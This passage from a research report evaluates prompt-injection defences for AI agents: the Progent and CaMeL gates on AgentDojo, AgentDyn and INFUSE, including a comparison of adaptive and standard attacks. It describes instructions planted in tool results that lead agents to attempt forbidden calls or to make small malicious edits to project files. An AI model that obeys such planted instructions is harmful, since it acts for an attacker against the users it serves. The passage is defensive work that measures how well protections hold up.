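Progent clearly reduced attack success, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one overall. The difference between 4.2% for the standard attack and 2.6% for the adaptive one means little, because the percentages correspond to only about 17 and 13 successful attacks across all three runs. The runs used the same cases, so their close agreement shows that the result is repeatable but doesn't show that it would hold for other tasks.

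No attacks succeeded in the workspace tests, even without a gate, because the small model read the planted instructions but answered only the user's question. Including these tests makes both the original problem and the risk that remains with a gate look smaller. Over banking and Slack alone, Progent reduced attack success from about 39% to 6%.

In the workspace, Progent halved the number of completed tasks and stopped no attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, to draft and update the policy. Some of the drop in completed tasks may be due to Qwen writing poor policies, since Shi and colleagues found almost no loss when GPT-4o wrote them.

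### Why a weak attack could give the same figures

An attack succeeds only if the agent attempts the harmful call and the gate lets it through. Roughly,

attack success rate = share of cases in which the agent attempts the call × share of those attempts that the gate allows

Two gates can have the same attack success rate even if one is much worse at blocking forbidden calls. Suppose an attack leads the agent to attempt a forbidden call in 40% of cases, and the gate allows 10% of those attempts. The attack success rate is 4%. If a weaker attack leads to attempts in only 10% of cases and a second gate allows 40% of them, the rate is also 4%.

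Narisetty and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in their test. Making the harmful action sound routine may have helped the attack get past the model that updates the policy, but it may also have made the agent less likely to act on the instruction. They could have checked this by running the adaptive attack without a gate, but they ran only the standard attack without one. Counting attempts separately, as Bouras and colleagues did in their 300 runs with CapScope and its alternatives, would also have helped.

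Narisetty and colleagues did not test computer-optimised attacks against the model, or attacks that used only permitted calls. The second kind matters more for the shop, because a gate lets permitted calls through however well it is coded. They conclude that their result is consistent with gates being harder to defeat than detectors, but does not establish it.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

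AgentDojo also favours gates that set their rules early, because only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) require this. *AgentDyn* has 560 attacked cases in shopping, software projects and daily life. In one shopping scenario, a refund goes through only after the agent fetches a one-time code from an email. The instruction to fetch the code arrives in a tool result, as an injection would, but the agent has to follow it.

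The tasks are also longer, averaging 7.1 steps instead of AgentDojo's 3.5, and the agent chooses from about 33 tools instead of 20. The next table gives results for four of the twelve models. Utility is measured with no attack, and attack success is defined as in AgentDojo.

| Model | Utility, no gate | Utility, Progent | Utility, CaMeL | Attack success, no gate | Attack success, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
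| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 0% | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 0% | 20.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 0% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 16.7% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the twelve models, so its attack success rate of zero doesn't show that it is a useful defense. Its fixed program cannot handle requests that the plan did not cover. Progent can revise its policy, but with so many tools, its model often failed to grant the right permissions. These mistakes accumulated until Progent blocked almost every useful tool. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Progent reduced utility by 55 percentage points and attack success by less than one point.

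These are close to worst-case results for gates that plan ahead, because every task was designed to disrupt the plan. The shop's refunds follow a fixed procedure and are probably more like AgentDojo's tasks. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so the results are weak evidence about gates that refer unusual cases to a person. They acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models, and the benchmark is more useful for measuring lost utility than security.

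Gates may still reduce the number of tasks that stronger models complete. CaMeL's losses on AssetOpsBench were smaller for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, but on AgentDyn, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed fewer tasks under Progent than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. A stronger model can write a better plan but still cannot plan for information that does not exist yet.

### From tool calls to shell commands

The agents in AgentDojo and AgentDyn request named tools. Many coding agents instead type commands into a shell, and gates have more trouble with these commands. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October with agents whose only tool ran one shell command per turn. The benchmark has 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and deploying software, and 56 attack goals.

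Nguyen and colleagues adapted two gates to shell commands. Their version of Progent identifies which programs a command starts and where it sends or writes data, then blocks anything outside a list drawn from the user's task. Their CaMeL-style gate also bases its rules only on the user's request, but it lacks CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model. They tested each gate on 200 combinations of attack and task per model. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged that the planted text had influenced what the agent did or decided. A language model also judged whether the agent completed the task under attack.

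| Model | Attack success: no gate / CaMeL-style / Progent | Utility: no gate / CaMeL-style / Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% / 31.5% / 35.0% | 48.5% / 41.5% / 43.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% / 31.9% / 30.5% | 23.6% / 25.0% / 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% / 43.0% / 43.0% | 54.0% / 31.5% / 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% / 55.2% / 63.5% | 71.5% / 64.5% / 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% / 9.2% / 27.1% | Not recorded |

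Neither gate reduced attack success by an amount the researchers could distinguish from chance. The only clear change was that attacks succeeded more often against Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Progent. However, the model's 6.5% attack success rate without a gate may be too low, because a spending limit cut its runs short in the main benchmark.

The attack measure can also understate how much harm gates prevent, because if the agent tries to run a harmful command and the gate blocks it, the judge may still decide that the planted text influenced the agent. A gate could in principle prevent all the damage and leave the rate unchanged. Stettler and colleagues avoided this problem in some of their Skilder scenarios by scoring the model's behaviour separately from what the server allowed. Nguyen and colleagues have a second measure, which looks for concrete traces such as altered files, but their results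 for these two gates use the judge. So the table is weak evidence that the gates failed to prevent harm.

The evidence on utility is better. Progent reduced the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% for three of the four models with utility figures. The CaMeL-style gate generally caused a smaller reduction. Both results are for gates adapted to shell commands, and a version built for shell commands from the start might do better.

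In the same benchmark, training the model helped more. Meta-SecAlign, a set of models trained to resist injection, reduced attack success by 55% in the smaller version and 74% in the larger, compared with the models it was built from. But the benchmark used fixed attacks, and Meta-SecAlign is among the twelve defences whose earlier results did not hold under adaptive testing.

### Why tool calls are easier to check

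A structured tool call keeps its arguments separate, so the shop's gate can find the amount of a refund and compare it with £30. Shi and colleagues designed Progent to check tool calls because calls, unlike the model's reasoning, have a fixed structure.

The effect of a shell command may depend on things that its text does not contain. Suppose the support agent had a shell and ran a script on a file of pending refunds. The command would contain only the two file names, so to apply the £30 limit, a gate would have to work out what the script does with the amounts and accounts in the file. Programs also interpret their arguments in different ways, and one command can combine several programs. A gate will block ordinary work if it refuses every command it cannot interpret, and miss attacks if it allows them.

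Reading the command correctly may still not be enough to stop an attack. Some of INFUSE's attackers want small changes to a project, such as a different version number in one of its files, and an agent that maintains the project needs permission to edit that file anyway. The same problem arises in the 17% of AgentDojo cases where the tools for the user's task are also sufficient for the attack, but it is likely to be more common with coding agents because their permissions are so broad.

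The shop's support agent can do its job with its three tools and doesn't need a shell. A coding agent usually does need one, so its sandbox has to do more to restrict what the agent can do.

### Which figures can be compared?

The last table puts the main results side by side. Readers can compare rows that share a benchmark and model, but the other rows differ in the model, tasks, attacks or definition of success. For instance, the two AgentDojo results for Progent used different models and different numbers of tasks, so the gap between 1.0% and 4.2% is not evidence of an error in either study. The table also reports overhead in different units. Fifteen times as many model calls could mean more or less than fifteen times as many tokens, depending on the length of each call.

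| Gate and model | Test | Attack success, without and with the gate | Utility, without and with the gate | Other cost | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o | AgentDojo, two attack goals left out | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same | Approval needed for 6% of policy updates | No other row |
| Progent, Qwen2.5-7B | AgentDojo, 24 user tasks | 25.8% → 4.2% (2.6% with the adaptive attack) | 45.2% → 27.1%, under attack | About 15 times the model calls | No other row |
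| CaMeL, o3 | AgentDojo | None succeeded within its scope | 84% → 77%, under attack | About 2.8 times the tokens | No other row |
| Progent, GPT-4o | AgentDyn | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 6.7%, no attack | — | CaMeL on AgentDyn |
| CaMeL, GPT-4o | AgentDyn | 37.8% → 0% | 53.3% → 0%, no attack | — | Progent on AgentDyn |
| Progent adapted to a shell, GPT-4o-mini | INFUSE, judged by a language model | 46.5% → 43.0% | 54.0% → 17.0%, under attack | — | CaMeL-style gate on INFUSE |
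| CaMeL-style gate for a shell, GPT-4o-mini | INFUSE, judged by a language model | 46.5% → 43.0% | 54.0% → 31.5%, under attack | — | Progent on INFUSE |
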